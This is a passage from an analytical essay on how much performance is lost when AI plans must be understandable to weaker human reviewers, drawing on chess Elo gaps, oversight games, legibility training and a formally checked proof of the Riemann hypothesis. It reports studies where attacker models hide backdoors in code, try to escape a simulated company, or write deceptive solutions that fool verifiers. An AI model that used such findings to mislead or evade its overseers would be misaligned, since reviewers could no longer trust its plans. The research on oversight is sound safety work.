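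The same loss can be measured in years. A planner that gains 50 points a year needs four years to gain 200, so at first the rule holds its plans to the level of four years earlier. Five years later, that lag has grown to eight years. In Go, the best human is about ten years behind the best engine, so a reviewer with no checking margin would hold the engine to roughly its 2016 level.

Teaching can lower the cost by raising the reviewers' own strength or their margin. To keep the cost at 200 points while the planner gains 50 points a year, the sum of strength and margin would also have to rise by 50 points a year. A planner near the limit of possible performance would stop improving, as in the last column of the table, but few kinds of planning are known to have such a limit nearby.

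### Plans that are easy to follow once found

The model's biggest mistake is probably treating understanding as a single scale. A planner can find a plan that nobody else would have thought of but a much weaker reviewer can easily follow. In the AlphaZero teaching study, a grandmaster who missed a quiet queen move could explain its purpose well afterwards. If the strongest plans are often like this, requiring plans people understand could sacrifice little performance even when the gap is enormous.

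The value lost by requiring plans people understand depends on whether strong plans are also harder to understand. Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans whose values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The best will be worth about 32 more than the average plan. If reviewers understand a random tenth of the plans, the best plan they understand will be worth about 25 more than the average, so the requirement reduces the value of the best usable plan by about 7. If they understand only a random hundredth, the loss is about 17. But if the plans they don't understand are mostly the best ones, the loss could be much larger in both cases.

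Some evidence suggests that strong reasoning is harder to follow. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that trace part of the reasoning gains of language models to the places where training changed their wording most. It also mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves a set of puzzle games while planning in an algebraic shorthand it invented.

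These examples concern the working notes, but reviewers in an open agency judge the finished plan. A planner could work in a private shorthand and still produce a plan that anyone can follow. The notes matter more if reviewers suspect the planner of hiding its reasons.

### Overseers of stronger AI systems

The existing measurements closest to the model's Elo gap come from games between AI systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play each other, one as an overseer and one as an attacker trying to get past it. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. They also rated each model separately as an overseer and as an attacker in each game.

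They expected general ability to have no effect below some minimum, then to improve a model's play steadily, and finally to stop helping once the model plays perfectly. They found this pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. For four more realistic games, they fitted lines to the ratings and estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an attacker 400 points above it in general ability:

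| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the one hidden enemy in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a fault that the attacker hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

These rates already include help from AI systems of intermediate strength wherever it improved the odds. The 51.7% in Debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random. In chess, a player rated 400 points below the opponent scores about 9%. In three of the games, overseeing was therefore hardly easier than winning on equal terms against an opponent that much stronger, and the overseers seem to have had almost no checking margin.

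That comparison is rough, because a one-point gain in general ability does not equal a one-point gain in skill at each game. The estimate for Backdoor Code may also be too pessimistic. In the actual games, even the strongest attackers did not clearly succeed more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers were better at inserting a working fault, but overseers caught their working faults about as often as those of weaker attackers.

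Extra ability helped overseers more than attackers in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but it helped attackers more in Backdoor Code. A rise in everyone's ability could therefore make some kinds of oversight easier and others harder, even if the gap stayed the same.

All the overseers were AI models, and the attackers misbehaved because they were instructed to. The games are also a harder test than understanding an honest plan, because the attackers tried to confuse the overseer, whereas an honest planner can try to make its plan clear. Reviewers may have a useful margin with an honest planner but lose most of it with a dishonest one, and they may not know which they are facing.

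### Chess engines built for weaker partners

When plans must be understandable to people, a planner can also lose less performance by choosing plans that a weaker person can use. In chess, people often copy an engine's move and then cannot find the right continuation. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines that avoid this problem and measured how much strength the engines gave up.

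The test was a team game in which each side had one strong engine and one copy of Maia, a program that imitates human players. This Maia had learned from people rated 1100 on Lichess, who are stronger than only about a fifth of the players there. Before every move, a coin flip decided whether the strong engine or Maia would choose it, and the two could not consult each other. If a strong engine steered the game into a position only it could handle, its partner would probably ruin the position a move later.

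The opposing team used a small version of Leela, which the researchers estimated at about 3050 Elo. They built three alternatives to it:

- The tree engine searches ahead using only Maia's moves and evaluations.
- The expector looks two half-moves ahead, allows for every outcome of the coin flips, and picks the move with the best average result.
- The attuned engine is Leela after further training on 10,000 of these team games.

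| Engine | Score with Maia against Leela's team | Score alone against Leela | Elo deficit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% | about 920 |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% | about 315 |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% | about 340 |

All three engines beat Leela's team, although they were far weaker than Leela on their own. The expector lost 0.21 percentage points more winning chance per move than Leela, but its Maia partner lost 0.84 points less per move than Leela's Maia partner. In "hand and brain", a variant in which the strong engine names a type of piece and Maia chooses the move, the tree engine did best, with 60%.

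The deficits in the last column show how much strength an engine can lose by making moves that a weaker partner can easily use. A loss of 315 points when the engine plays on its own is more than the entire starting cost in the simple model. But these engines had to leave a position Maia could use after every move, because Maia might choose the next one. In an open agency, capable systems can carry out the whole plan, so the reviewers need only understand it, and less performance may be lost.

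Part of the gain also came from leading the opponents' Maia into mistakes, which has nothing to do with helping a reviewer. A version of the expector designed only to make its moves easier for its partner to use scored 57%, a gain of about 50 Elo points, while a version designed only to set traps for the other side scored 62.5%, a gain of almost 90.

The engines also adapted to a particular kind of partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength, the expector designed for Maia scored 44%. With models of 23 individual Lichess players, its median score was 53.3%. This supports the objection that understanding is not a single scale, since two partners of similar strength can need different moves. A planner that adapts to one reviewer may be hard for another to follow. None of these experiments paired an engine with a real person.

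*Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) applied the same idea to language models. During training, a stronger model wrote its answers jointly with a weaker one, so it earned a reward only if the weaker model could continue its work. Jiao and colleagues later tried this on competition mathematics. Both models started as copies of the same small model, but only one learned from the results. A coin flip at each new word decided which model would continue.

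After training, the model and its untrained partner took turns working the steps of a solution. The pair kept 99.8% of the score the trained model reached alone, compared with 94.3% after ordinary training. Working alone, the model did about as well as one given ordinary training, so it lost little performance by becoming easier to work with.

This is much better than the chess result, but the gap was much smaller because the weaker partner was the same model before training. The partner may also have succeeded by correcting mistakes or solving part of the problem itself. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a successful handover does not prove that the partner understood what came before.

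### Solutions written for checking

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker system can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), and called the resulting loss of accuracy a legibility tax. This is the most direct measurement so far of how much performance is lost by requiring legibility.

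The researchers trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then trained a larger model to play two roles: a helpful one that writes correct solutions the verifier accepts, and a sneaky one that writes wrong solutions the verifier also accepts. After each round, they trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

A model trained only to get the right answer reached about 80% accuracy, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge. A model trained to write solutions that a small verifier could check reached about 60%. As this training went on, people became better at judging honest solutions but worse at judging deceptive ones, whose errors had become more convincing.

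Much of the legibility tax may come from asking one model to solve the problem and explain it at the same time. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the work between a solver, which only has to be right, and a translator, which rewrites the solution for the verifier without changing the answer.

| Method | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
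| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model for both tasks, as in the earlier method | 22.3% |

The translator lost about one problem in the whole test. Kim and Lee suspect that the earlier method did so badly partly because the model had to write its proof without thinking first, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of splitting the work. They also did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

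An open agency could use a translator in the same way, between the planner and the reviewers, but the translator might learn to write a convincing explanation for whatever the planner proposes. In the experiment, the verifier learned from an answer key that showed which solutions were wrong. Nobody has an answer key for a new energy policy, so a verifier for such plans would have to learn from people's judgements or from results that take years to arrive.

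### More time and help from other AI systems

Reviewers could also get more time. Kaufman estimates that tripling thinking time in chess is worth about 200 Elo points. If this also held for reviewing plans, tripling the time would remove the initial loss in the simple model. Reviewers would need nine times the original time after five years and 27 times after ten, so a review that originally took one day would take almost a month.

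Giving reviewers more time therefore works well if the gap is fixed but poorly if it keeps growing. It also helps only reviewers who know what to examine. Someone who cannot judge the final position in a game of Go may calculate more variations without learning which is best. For urgent plans, such as the response to an epidemic, the delay could do more harm than choosing a weaker plan that people understand immediately.

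AI critics could save some of this time by pointing out the doubtful parts of a plan, but the evidence that they help people is mixed. According to Kirchner and colleagues, one earlier study found that debates did not make time-limited human judges more accurate, while later studies found benefits for human judges, including from debates between language models. Most of this research used questions about a story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters therefore knew more than the judge but did not necessarily reason better, which is the difference that matters for a superhuman planner.

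Reviewers could also use a chain of AI systems, in which people check a slightly stronger system, that system checks a stronger one, and so on up to the planner. Engels and colleagues worked out when this helps. Let D be the total gap in general ability and n the number of steps. Let h be the overseer's head start, meaning how many points better it is at the task than an attacker of equal general ability. If extra ability helps both sides equally,

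chance that every step succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − h)/400))]^n

More steps make each one easier, but every step has to succeed. For a gap of 500 points, the formula gives:

| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 15% | 18% | 16% |
| 600 points | 64% | 78% | 79% |

A chain therefore helps much only when overseeing is already much easier than attacking. The formula also holds only if failures at different steps are independent, and models with similar training may well miss the same things. Even a successful chain would break the rule as it stands. The people at the bottom would understand only the first system's work, and they would approve the final plan because they trust the chain.

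### Formal checking and the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that nobody has read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with no paper for people to read. Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics it drew on.

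The proof's correctness was settled within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. One checker took less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

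People only had to understand the short statement and have good reason to trust the checkers. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming the usual foundations of mathematics are sound. A mistake in one checker would also be unlikely to appear in all the others. Requiring reviewers to follow each step would have held back a correct proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics, while a rule that accepts formal checks would have delayed it by about a day.

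Understanding the proof is taking much longer. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain why it is true. Torres also reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. A written version exists, but it is 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

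On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of the proof that was about 76,000 lines long, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed every check the next day. The first plan an AI finds may therefore be far more complicated than it needs to be, and reviewers could ask for a simpler version before rejecting it. But the shortest version is not the easiest to read. The edition that Sernau's team posted for readers is about four times as long.

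Even the shorter proof has not yet led to a full explanation. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page draft written with the help of several AI systems, still rests on thirteen assumptions it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out one necessary bound. If mathematicians fully understand the proof in a few years, a strict rule would only have delayed the theorem's use by those years.

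Formal checking works here because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove and agree on which steps are valid. Most plans have neither advantage. A vaccination campaign's success depends on how the virus changes, whether factories deliver on time and whether people turn up, and no set of axioms covers these.

A computer can still formally check some parts of a plan. Suppose an AI designs a new water network and the software that controls its pumps. A computer could prove that the software never lets the pressure exceed a given limit, so reviewers would not need to read the code. They would still have to judge whether the old pipes can withstand that pressure.
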